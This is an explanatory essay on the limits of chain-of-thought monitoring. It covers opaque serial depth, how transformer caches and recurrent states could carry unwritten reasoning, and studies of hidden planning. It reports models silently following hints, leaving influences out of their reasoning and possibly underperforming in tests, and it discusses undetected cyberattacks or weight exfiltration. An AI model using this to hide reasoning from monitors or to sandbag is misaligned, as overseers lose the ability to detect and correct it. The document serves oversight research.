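# Hidden serial computation in recurrent state and the limits of chain-of-thought monitoring

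## Why hard reasoning in language models tends to be written down

A large language model is a program that extends a prompt one small piece of text at a time, running again on the whole text after each addition. Since 2024, developers have trained many of these models to work through a problem in writing before they answer, because this improves their performance on hard tasks. The text a model writes while working towards an answer is called its chain of thought (CoT).

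Overseers can read this text too. In CoT monitoring, a person or another model reads the chain of thought for signs of unwanted behaviour, such as cheating on a test or sabotaging a piece of work. Some signs are explicit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) cites reasoning that contained the words "Let's hack". Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell, from the material it receives, what a model is doing and why. It seems to be falling. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reported more trouble monitoring their newest models, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026). OpenAI wrote that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded". How long models will keep writing down their reasoning depends on why they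 do it, and part of the reason is how information moves inside them.

### Three tokens, two kinds of network

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often thousands of them. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector from the previous one. The model then converts the final result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. A single run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces the next token.

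Nearly all leading models are transformers or close relatives. A transformer layer has a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately, and an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens. For every token, attention computes three more vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, turns the matches into weights, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. The keys and values of past tokens never change, so the program stores them in a key-value cache, or KV cache.

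When a three-layer transformer processes the tokens "cats", "chase" and "mice", each layer stores a key and a value at "cats" and passes a new vector upward. At "chase", each layer reads what that same layer stored at "cats". At "mice", each layer reads what it stored at both earlier tokens.

The longest route from "cats" to the result at "mice" uses all three layers and crosses between tokens twice. Layer 1's output at "cats" supplies the key and value that layer 2 stores for "cats" and can read at "chase". Layer 2's output at "chase" supplies the key and value that layer 3 stores for "chase" and reads at "mice". The route ends there because there is no fourth layer, so another thousand tokens between "cats" and "mice" would not make it longer.

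A recurrent network handles the past differently. It keeps a recurrent state, a store of numbers, usually of fixed size, which it updates at each token and passes to the next. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, write a recurrent layer as a function that takes in the current token's vector and the previous state and returns a new vector and a new state. With one such layer and a starting state h₀, the example runs:

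- "cats": h₁ = f(cats, h₀)
- "chase": h₂ = f(chase, h₁)
- "mice": h₃ = f(mice, h₂)

A recurrent layer takes its own output from the previous token as input. Over three tokens, one layer makes three updates in sequence, each depending on the one before, and over a thousand tokens it would make a thousand. In a three-layer recurrent network, the longest path through three tokens is five layer-steps, compared with three in a three-layer transformer. Over a thousand tokens, the longest path is 1,002 layer-steps in the recurrent network and still three in the transformer.

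That count is an upper limit, and how many of the steps must be serial depends on the update. If the new state is a nonlinear function of the old one (a nonlinear recurrence), the program generally has to run the updates one after another. In a linear recurrence, the update has the form h₂ = a·h₁ + b, where a and b depend only on the input. Two such updates merge into a single update of the same form, so a computer can combine a thousand of them in about ten serial rounds of pairwise merging. Many recurrent language models in use today are linear in this sense, so claims about "recurrent models" in general are suspect.

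Oren and colleagues also point out that a transformer fits the recurrent equation if the whole KV cache counts as its state, which grows by one row per token. Both designs therefore carry hidden state from token to token, but a recurrent layer computes its new state from its old one at every token, while a transformer layer only appends rows. Nothing in a transformer layer's cache depends on older rows of that same cache, except through text the model has written.

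### The argument from information flow

Korbak and colleagues, some forty researchers from AI companies, universities and government institutes, argue that a model would probably have to plan dangerous actions such as carrying out a serious cyberattack or copying its own weights to an outside computer without anyone noticing. Planning needs working memory, where the model can keep intermediate results and build on them.

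They then ask where a transformer could keep such results. Its computation can be drawn as a grid, with tokens running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains, in restating the argument, that information can move up to a higher layer or right to a later token, but not down. A result computed at layer 40 can affect layer 41 of a later token but not layer 10. The only exception is a written token, which leaves at the top and re-enters at the bottom as part of the text, where all the layers can process it. A sequence of dependent steps too long for the stack of layers must therefore pass through the text at some point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formally define the length of the longest unwritten route as opaque serial depth, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization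 of opaque serial depth* notes that it does not accumulate over a written chain of thought.

A long computation needs many serial steps only if those steps are dependent on one another. A transformer could in principle add a thousand numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2026) describes problems as "inherently serial" when each step needs the result of the last, so that little of the work can be done in parallel. Its examples include physical simulations and sequential decision-making. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention planning in Markov decision processes (a standard model of choosing actions whose results depend partly on chance), which, based on a theorem, very probably has no shallow parallel solution.

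The argument so far is about architecture, and it shows only that some information has to go through the tokens, which may not be much. If a task takes 600 dependent steps and a model has 60 layers that each perform one step, the model needs ten forward passes, linked by nine written tokens that could hardly give a full account of the 600 steps.

Reading the chain of thought is useful only if people can understand it, which is an empirical premise. Models learn to write by imitating human text, and Korbak and colleagues expect this training to leave a strong habit of using words in their ordinary meanings. Their "externalized reasoning property" combines two claims, that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for hard enough tasks, and that humans can understand it by default. The first claim would fail if developers changed the architecture, and the second would fail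 if they changed the training enough. Korbak and colleagues list both changes as threats.

### Necessity and propensity

There are thus two reasons to expect readable reasoning. A model may be unable to do the task without writing (necessity), or it may tend to write out its reasoning even when it does not need to (propensity). Korbak and colleagues could not say how much each had contributed to the success of monitoring so far.

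Evidence that models need to write down hard reasoning came the same summer, in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025). Gemini models often followed a simple planted hint to a wrong answer without mentioning it. They rarely followed a hint that took real computation, and when they did, they mostly wrote out the working. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on eleven models from six families. All eleven followed simple hints more often than chance, but most silently followed complex hints at only about the chance rate. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't establish why a model ignores a complex hint. The model may be unable to decode it, or may be less inclined to act on it once it has to spell it out.

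Whether a chain of thought is necessary also depends on both the model and the task. Dhoot and colleagues measured this need as accuracy with a chain of thought minus accuracy without. On hints that required multiplying large numbers, most models needed a chain of thought, but Claude Opus 4.8 gained at most 0.12 from one. As models improve, they can also do more without writing. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...*, asked two OpenAI models to take the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters of his surname, and give the chemical element with that atomic number, all without any written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra was right in all 20 tries, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 30% of them. Describing Belgrade by its place on the Danube instead of naming it added a step, and accuracy fell to 70% for Astra and zero for Sol. Subramani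 puts the limit at roughly four or five such steps for Astra and two or three for Sol. The test was informal and used 24 prompts, but the gap between the models is wide.

Even where the chain of thought is necessary, it may leave out the part a monitor is looking for. Korbak and colleagues recognized that the text might contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating reasoning stays hidden. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) showed something similar in a harmless setting in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave models medical cases so hard that the chance of a correct diagnosis without a chain of thought was below 1%. Then they compared how often the models were right with and without a given fact about the patient. If a model is right in 50 of 100 attempts when it knows the patient's sex and in 40 when it does not, then that fact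 influenced at least 10 of the 50 correct answers. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never mentioned either influence.

This does not contradict Emmons and colleagues. The diagnosis took many steps, but the patient's sex may have influenced it in hardly any, and that influence did not have to pass through the text. Bürger and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that monitoring becomes reliable when the suspect reasoning *itself* needs many consecutive forward passes. This leaves open whether the worst actions need that much reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many do, particularly those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they treat the question as unsettled.

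Models' propensity to write out reasoning they could do silently is a weaker guarantee, but it has held up fairly well so far. Across five kinds of hint that took some decoding, Dhoot and colleagues never saw a model follow a kind of hint silently more than 30% of the time, even where it could have decoded the hint without writing. Models were less forthcoming about the simplest hints, where the wrong answer appeared in the data around the question, and GPT-5.5 was the least forthcoming. The architecture doesn't enforce this habit. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that it comes from the later stages of training, and warn that it could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor. Because a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning on an easy task, a chain of thought with nothing incriminating in it is poor evidence of safety on such a task.

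### Hidden information and hidden steps

A transformer with full attention retains most earlier information, because every later token can attend to the cached vectors of every earlier one. But it can't process those vectors for long without writing. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* ("neuralese" is a name for reasoning in vectors instead of words) quotes a comparison from the scenario *AI 2027*, which likens a model without a recurrent memory to a person with short-term memory loss who must keep writing thoughts down to know what is going on. The comparison is right that the model needs to write, but wrong to attribute this to memory loss.

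How much a model can think unseen depends on how much information it can pass between tokens without writing it down, and on how many dependent steps it can take without writing. A transformer can pass a lot of information this way. Oren and colleagues measured a cache of 2.18 gigabytes for 4,096 tokens in LLaMA-2-7B, a mid-sized model from Meta. That is about half a megabyte per token, while a written token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits. Experiments are needed to show how much of the cache's capacity serves hidden reasoning. However, a transformer can take few dependent steps without writing. *13 arguments about a transition to neuralese AIs* says that the inscrutable thinking can span the whole reasoning trace, but "it just has to remain shallow".

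The concern about recurrence is mainly about how many serial steps a model can take without writing them down. A recurrent state goes back through the same layer at every token, so it might carry on a line of unwritten reasoning for as long as the text lasts. Transformers also pass unwritten information along, through the KV cache. This is a common reply to the concern, but it mainly addresses the amount of information carried, not the number of serial steps. For example, a recurrent state of a thousand numbers holds far less than LLaMA-2-7B caches for a single token, yet a nonlinear network can update that state a thousand times in a row.

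## Opaque serial depth: measuring how much reasoning can go unwritten

To gauge how far a model can reason without writing, a March 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind borrows a measure from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires. Counting layers would be the obvious method, but they point out that nobody has settled what a layer is. A transformer layer rescales its vectors several times, and one engineer might count every rescaling as a separate layer. Attention also takes more sequential steps than a plain matrix multiplication.

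### The depth of a circuit

A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations called gates, joined by wires that each carry one number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. The other applies a function that is smooth, or made of smooth pieces, to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. With enough hardware to run many gates at once, depth is roughly the time the calculation takes.

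Because a gate accepts at most two numbers, a circuit has to add a long list in pairs, which takes log₂ n rounds for n numbers, rounded up. Most of a neural network's computation consists of such sums, so base-2 logarithms appear throughout the calculations below.

Many different circuits can compute the same function. The depth of a network f is the depth of the shallowest one:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of reasonable size ( max over paths P in C ( length of P ) )

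Taking the minimum makes the measure independent of how engineers wrote the program. If a network adds numbers one by one, the extra steps don't count, because another circuit could add them in pairs. "Reasonable size" means that the number of gates is at most polynomial in the number of parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Without that limit, a shallow circuit could replace any network by storing its output for every possible input in a huge table.

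The depth described so far is for one run of a network. A language model runs again for every token, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the whole session as one large circuit, in which each run's output token feeds into the later runs. The analyst marks certain nodes of this circuit as readable, and a path ends when it reaches one. Opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest stretch between readable nodes. In an ordinary transformer every token is readable, so the deepest stretch is the last forward pass, which has the most text to attend to.

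Complexity theory helps explain why this number matters. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues explain that a model that answers in one forward pass is in effect a circuit of fixed depth, so however wide it is, it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve when their gates can take majority votes. But the result applies to problems whose size grows without limit, so it can't be used to determine whether 60 layers are enough to plan a particular cyberattack.

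### From nine steps to eleven thousand

Brown-Cohen and colleagues first work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four numbers each, and one output. After each hidden layer, the network applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by four weights, all at the same time (1 step), and applies ReLU (1 step), for a depth of 2.
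- The second hidden layer multiplies (1 step), adds up four products for each of its numbers (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies (1 step) and adds up four products (2 steps), for a depth of 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. This is an upper bound, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is probably intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the steps in a circuit they can write down. A low figure is therefore more informative than a high one, because it rules out long hidden sequences of steps, while a high figure may only mean that nobody has found a shallower circuit.

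They did the same count by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, with T as the number of tokens in the text:

| Model | Layers | Depth for T tokens | Depth at maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

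In the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the last 512 tokens, and each has a depth of 169 steps. Attention accounts for 71 of these steps and the feed-forward part for 28. Four rescalings of the vector, which keep its numbers in a workable range, take 68, and adding results back to the vector takes 2. The attention figure includes another 14 steps of rescaling, so rescaling takes 82 steps in all, nearly half the layer's depth. The other four layers attend to the whole text, and each has a depth of 181 at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Converting tokens to vectors and back adds 48, so the model's total depth is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

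The depth per layer varies little across the family, from about 173 in the smallest model to 188 in the largest. Layer count is therefore a reasonable proxy for depth in ordinary transformers, and Redwood Research likewise found a strong correlation between the two in open models. The circuit measure is more useful for designs in which a layer has no obvious meaning.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that computes a bound from a model's code in seconds, whereas a careful count by hand can take hours. Its bounds for the Gemma models are about 28% too high because it misses some simplifications. They also ran it on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks. The bound was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which has a similar number of parameters active per token. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models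 are probably shallower than ordinary ones, but the comparison is loose because the mixture model had 28 layers to Gemma's 48 and they evaluated it on 512 tokens instead of 128,000.

### How depth grows with layers and tokens

Exact counts are laborious, and they are impossible for designs that exist only on paper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also derive how depth scales, ignoring constant factors, with the number of layers L, the number of tokens T and the width D (the length of the vector at each token).

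| Design | Longest unreadable path | Depth grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Up through L layers | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent blocks | Up through L layers and across T tokens | (L + T) log D |
| Hidden states fed back as input for K steps | Up through L layers, K times over | L × K × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory kept between sessions | Through every past session that wrote to the memory | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

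The transformer formula contains T only inside a logarithm, because attention reads all earlier tokens at once and sums over them in pairs, whereas the recurrent formula grows linearly with T. For 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and 131,072 tokens, the transformer formula gives 60 × (17 + 12) = 1,740. The recurrent formula gives (60 + 131,072) × 12, or about 1.57 million, which is about 900 times as much.

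It would be a mistake to apply that comparison to every recurrent model, because (L + T) log D describes the circuit that runs the recurrence one token after another, whereas the definition uses the shallowest circuit. A linear recurrence has a much shallower one, since 131,072 of its updates can be merged in 17 rounds. Redwood Research therefore rates Mamba, a linear-recurrence model, as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer, even when it runs token by token in practice. Delta-rule models such as Kimi K3 are somewhat deeper than Mamba, but their depth still grows with powers of log T rather than T. The depth of nonlinear recurrences generally does grow with T. The formula is therefore an upper bound for all recurrent blocks, and some designs fall far below it.

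### Which nodes count as readable

All these results depend on where the paths end. If a 10,000-token chain of thought stopped counting as readable, a transformer's opaque serial depth would increase by a factor of roughly 10,000, even though the network had not changed.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the choice to the person applying the measure and suggest two ways to make it. One is to ask someone who sees only the node's contents about the model's reasoning, and check the answers. The other is to examine how far the later stages of training have pushed the node away from imitating human writing. They judge that training models to solve problems has so far shaped the chain of thought less than training them to imitate human text, but warn that this could change as developers do more problem-solving training.

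Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, turned the second approach into a fixed rule, first in a blog post of September 2026 and then in a longer paper. A node counts as readable, or "natural-language-rooted", under three conditions:

- The model learned to produce human-understandable material at that node during pre-training, the long first phase in which it imitates existing data. Code, data files and images qualify as well as prose.
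- The node outputs only tokens that got their meaning in pre-training, apart from a few special markers with a meaning people can look up.
- Developers have not altered the model so that it treats the tokens as some other type of data, such as an encoding of its own internal vectors.

Redwood Research adds that training must never send gradients backward through a readable token, since that would treat the token as another adjustable vector. It calls the resulting measure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth.

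Developers can apply this rule before they train a model because it requires only the architecture, the training recipe and the planned use, which makes it suitable for policy. Redwood Research's *proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* uses opaque serial depth as its baseline for what companies should disclose. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped develop the original measure, told 80,000 Hours that a limit on opaque serial depth would be "definitely doable", preferably as an industry standard.

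The two groups disagree about some experimental models that pass on a mixture of tokens at each step instead of committing to one. A mixture of 70% "cat" and 30% "dog", for example, is passed on as a blend of the two tokens' vectors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard these mixtures as readable, because they still consist of tokens and the training has not changed. Redwood Research regards them as unreadable, because pre-training included no blended vectors and no piece of language corresponds to one. If a model takes a thousand such steps, its opaque serial depth is that of a single forward pass if the mixtures count as readable, and a thousand times that if they don't.

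Shah described a test that could help settle the matter for a given model. It keeps only the few most probable tokens in the mixture and checks whether performance drops. He predicts that it wouldn't, which would suggest that the improbable tokens held no hidden information. He also thinks that enough further training could teach a model to treat the mixture as a plain list of numbers, and the tokens would then mean nothing. If he is right, a model that starts out readable could become unreadable during training without any change to its architecture.

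A node can also be readable without explaining the reasoning behind it. Text diffusion models write a whole passage at once and then revise it over many rounds. Both groups count the intermediate drafts as readable when the model passes only text from one round to the next. But if one draft contains "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7", a reader can see that the model changed its guess but not why. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this example to distinguish understanding the contents of a computation from understanding the reasoning behind it. An ordinary chain of thought often provides both, because it imitates how people write out their working.

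### Why Gemma 3 1B has two depths

NLS depth also uses different gates. Each one takes two 32-bit values and returns one, and it can apply any function whatever to them. Redwood Research replaces the polynomial limit on size with a fixed ceiling of 10²⁶ gates, since "polynomial" has a clear meaning only for a whole family of ever larger networks. For an ordinary transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, this gives approximately

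NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up.

Six large sums in each layer produce most of this depth. Three run over the width d and add log₂ d each. They compute attention's queries, keys and values, combine attention's results, and expand the vector in the feed-forward part. The feed-forward part then sums over the expanded vector, which is typically four times as long, and this adds log₂ d + 2. Matching a query with a key means summing about 128 products, which adds 7. The weighted sum of the values runs over all S tokens and adds log₂ S. Everything else in the layer adds about 8.

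Consider a model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens. The base-2 logarithms of the width and length are 12 and 17. Each layer has a depth of 48 + 17 + 17 = 82, so the model has a depth of 60 × 82 = 4,920. Doubling the length of the text adds 60 steps, doubling the width adds 240, and doubling the number of layers adds 4,920.

Redwood Research's detailed count for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found. Redwood lowered the count in three ways. Gemma's numbers are 16 bits each, so two fit on one 32-bit wire and a long sum needs one fewer round (packing). A gate can apply any function to its two inputs, so it can multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the products and apply ReLU in a single step, where Brown-Cohen and colleagues count three (fusing). And a circuit can compute the factor for rescaling a vector while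 multiplying that vector by the next matrix, and apply the factor afterwards (parallelizing).

| Part of Gemma 3 1B | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Attention part of a short-range layer, with rescaling | 106 | 45 |
| Feed-forward part, with rescaling | 63 | 28 |
| Whole short-range layer (22 of them) | 169 | 73 |
| Whole full-range layer (4 of them) | 181 | 79 |
| Converting tokens to vectors and back | 48 | 32 |
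| Total | 4,490 | 1,954 |

Much of the difference comes from the rescaling, which the second method does almost entirely in parallel with other computation. Packing and fusing depend on Redwood Research's more generous gates, but computing in parallel mostly requires a harder search for a shallow circuit, and it would lower the depth under the original definition too. Both totals are valid upper bounds on NLS depth. The absolute number is therefore not very informative, and a company could halve its reported depth by putting more effort into the calculation. Redwood Research suggests that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's, with equal effort on both calculations.

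### Where the measure goes wrong

A depth of 4,920 overstates how many steps of reasoning a model can take, because multiplying a vector by one matrix uses up a dozen of those 4,920. Tests of what models can do without a chain of thought use far shorter sequences. In one test in *The NCRI domains*, the model gets a starting number and a list of instructions, such as to subtract 9 if the number is above 10 and otherwise double it, and must report the final result. The easiest problems have two or three steps and the hardest have twelve. Models manage perhaps five or ten steps, compared with a ceiling in the thousands. How much of that gap a future model closes will depend on its training, so an overseer cannot predict it from the architecture alone.

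Redwood Research considered measuring these capabilities directly instead, and recommends doing both. But a model may perform below its ability in a direct test, and fine-tuning it to perform at its best may teach it things it could not do before. Direct tests also can't be run on models that don't exist yet.

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times for each token, so looping the whole stack k times multiplies its depth by k. Because every loop uses the same weights, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* tentatively suggests that such a model is a little less expressive, and so slightly easier to monitor, than one with the same depth but separate weights for each layer. It also points out that a developer may be able to increase the number of loops after training with almost no effort. The model's depth therefore depends on a setting as well as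 on its design. Redwood Research proposes tracking the greatest depth in actual use, and ideally also the greatest depth at which the model would still work well.

NLS depth also doesn't account for whether the text is garbled. If a model's chain of thought drifts into gibberish during training, its tokens still count as readable because they began as ordinary language. Redwood Research chose this deliberately, because nobody can predict before training how legible the text will stay, and because requiring legibility would tempt companies to train their models to write clean-looking English, which could make the text less honest. The reasoning is sound, but a model can therefore have a low NLS depth and a chain of thought that no monitor can follow. NLS depth can show that long reasoning must pass through tokens, but whether anyone can understand those tokens has to be measured separately.

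The opposite error is to count steps that could not hold any reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has a much higher NLS depth than similar models. It runs the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which repeatedly normalizes a small table of numbers, twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run adds 100 steps, so together they add 100 × 2 × 61 = 12,200. But each run takes in just 16 numbers from earlier layers and uses no learned parameters, so Redwood Research is surely right that it "is clearly not capable of any dangerous opaque cognition". Redwood regards the high score as a flaw in the definition.

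Leaving out the normalization algorithm shortens the longest path by only 25%, because depth counts a single path and another route through the layers then becomes the longest. That route must still be at least 9,150 steps long (three quarters of 12,200). The approximate formula gives about 5,400 for a standard 61-layer transformer with a width of 8,192 and a million tokens of text, so the normalization may not fully explain the difference.

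One remedy would be bigger gates. A gate with two 256-bit inputs could take in all 16 numbers and do the normalization in one step, but the definition would then need a new rule to stop a single gate from computing a whole learned part of a network. Redwood Research would also like a version that weights each path by the amount of computation along it. Until such a version exists, interpreting a high score requires checking which operations produce it.

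Because opaque serial depth is a minimum over circuits, a model could in theory get a low score from an artificial circuit that is shallower than the real computation and that nobody would build. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the limit on circuit size excludes giant lookup tables but perhaps not every other circuit of this kind. For practical decisions, they suggest that experts consider only circuits that seem natural, which brings back some of the judgement that the mathematical definition removed.

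Depth does not measure the amount of hidden computation. Redwood Research concedes that NLS depth might barely change if a developer let a thousand cooperating, deeply recurrent models communicate in internal vectors instead of English. To cover such cases, it proposes also measuring the total computation in any group of models that interact without readable text.

### Slow growth in open models

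Ordinary transformers have not been getting much deeper. Redwood Research finds that, across open models, NLS depth grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters (those a model uses for any one token), with a fitted exponent of 0.26. A model with ten times as many active parameters tends to have about 1.8 times the depth. The Gemma family fits this trend reasonably well. Its largest model has about 27 times the parameters of its smallest, so the exponent predicts 2.4 times the depth, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate 2.6 times.

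To convert this to a yearly rate, Redwood Research assumes that developers follow a standard recipe in which the number of active parameters grows as the square root of training compute. Depth then grows as the eighth root of compute. The compute behind leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so depth would grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year and double every three to four years. Developers have instead increased serial computation by letting models write for longer, and that computation passes through text.

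No open model that reasons in a chain of thought has an NLS depth above 17,000, and Redwood Research would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The estimate for closed models is a guess, because companies keep those architectures secret. The forecast also assumes that developers will keep building the same kind of model. If a developer ran the whole stack of layers twice for every token, depth would double immediately, whereas at the trend rate doubling would take more than three years.

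## The ordinary transformer: what the key-value cache carries between tokens

Transformers already carry hidden information from token to token in the key-value cache, so there is a serious argument that overseers who accept this risk in transformers have little more to fear from a recurrent state. A transformer could choose a course of action early in a text, keep it in the cache for thousands of tokens and act on it at the end, with no sign of it in the text. It could also examine a different option at each of a hundred tokens and compare the results at a later one. And it never has to overwrite its cache, whereas a recurrent state of fixed size has to lose old material to make room for new.

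Most of that is correct. The trouble comes when a model tries to build on what it has stored.

### A plan that stays out of the text

Suppose a 60-layer transformer is writing a comparison of two laptops. At token 100, the output of layer 20 comes to represent an intention to recommend the second laptop.

- At token 100, layer 21 turns that output into a key and a value and stores both. The forward pass carries on to layer 60 and produces an ordinary word, such as "battery".
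- At token 150, layer 21's attention picks out this entry and adds its value to token 150's vector.
- The rest of the forward pass at token 150, up to layer 60, can now use the intention in choosing the next word.

For fifty tokens the intention existed only in the cache, and the model could read it at token 10,000 as easily as at token 150. But layers 1 to 20 can't read it at any token, because each layer reads only its own cache entries, and these layers stored theirs for token 100 before the intention had formed.

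Keeping the plan therefore takes little computation, but developing it uses up layers. If layer 21 revises the plan at token 150, the revised version first enters the cache at layer 22. If a later token revises it again, the next version enters at layer 23. Forty revisions bring the plan to the top of the stack, where no layer remains to read it. The model could have made all forty at token 100, in a single forward pass. Spreading them over many tokens lets it take account of later text and work on more things at once, but doesn't lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps.

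When the context grows from 1,024 tokens to 131,072, the largest Gemma 3 model has 128 times as many vectors to compute with at each layer. But its depth, by the formula of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, rises by about 1%, from 11,522 to 11,662.

### Seventeen bits down, 65,536 bits up

Only the written token goes back to the first layer, and it carries at most about 17 bits (the base-2 logarithm of a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens). A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, about 3,800 times as much.

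Each layer has such a vector, and some models use larger ones. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that the vectors in DeepSeek V3, a large open model, have about 7,000 numbers. At sixteen bits per number, each vector takes about 112,000 bits, while a token from the model's vocabulary of 129,000 carries only 17 bits.

These figures are all upper bounds. A predictable word carries far less than 17 bits. A vector has to represent the text itself as well as any plans, and small rounding errors make some of its capacity unusable. Still, the figures don't support the claim that a transformer lacks room for hidden information.

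For serial reasoning, whether a channel leads back to the first layer matters more than how much information it carries. Seventeen bits are enough to specify one of 131,072 numbers. When a model writes "112" as an intermediate result, that result enters at layer 1, so all 60 layers are available for the next step. The cache can supply much more information at layer 21, but only 40 layers remain to process it.

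### Whether models prepare for later tokens

The cache has room for information that could help with later tokens, but that doesn't show that models use it to prepare for them. A language model is trained to predict the next token, so it isn't obvious why it would compute anything else. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, pointed to a reason in the training procedure. When a model predicts token 150 badly, training also adjusts the computation at token 100 whose cached results the model used at token 150. Training can thus teach a model to compute things that help only with later tokens, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. Their alternative, the breadcrumbs hypothesis, is that whatever helps the model predict the next token also happens to help with later ones.

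To separate the two, they trained some models "myopically", blocking the part of the training signal that runs from later predictions back to earlier tokens. A myopic model can still read its cache, but training doesn't teach it to store anything there for later tokens. If it does worse than a normal model, the difference measures how much pre-caching helps.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which preparation helps. Each position in a sequence receives a random number x and a switch. The model must output x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers if it is on. A two-layer transformer can do this if every position computes its own sine in layer 1, so that layer 2 only has to add up ten finished values. Without preparation, a single position has to compute ten sines in one layer. When the switch was always on, the normal model's error was 0.0074,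 while the myopic model's was 1.26, no better than always answering zero. The normal model prepared even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about 90% of the sines it computed went unused.

The effect was much weaker on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) both ways. The normal version reached a loss (prediction error) of 3.28, and the myopic version reached 3.40. A version that could read nothing from earlier tokens reached 5.33. Access to earlier tokens therefore lowered the loss by 2.05, and preparation accounted for 0.12 of that, or about 6%. The gap widened with size in the Pythia family of models, which they tested up to 2.8 billion parameters. All of these models are tiny by present standards, and the training texts were only 64 tokens long, so the experiment doesn't show how much today's models prepare.

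More recent evidence also favours breadcrumbs on average. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), researchers trained a simple linear map to guess upcoming tokens from the internal vectors of Google's Gemma 2, then checked which of the model's features the map relied on. At every distance up to five tokens ahead, the map relied less on pre-cached features than on features that served the immediate prediction. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence about typical text, where most words need no plan, but an average like this could easily hide occasional planning.

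How far ahead a model prepares depends a lot on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on artificial grammars held information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths also held a good deal about more distant tokens. Early choices matter more in finding a path, so this is roughly what we would expect if models prepare when it helps.

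### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

The best-known case of unwritten planning involves a couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic then offered to customers. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the model's internal computation using features that people can often label. This let them trace which features influenced which, then test the result by altering features in the original model.

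The researchers gave the model a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model wrote a second line comparing his hunger to that of a starving rabbit. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. Anthropic reported that the team had set out to show that the model did *not* plan ahead.

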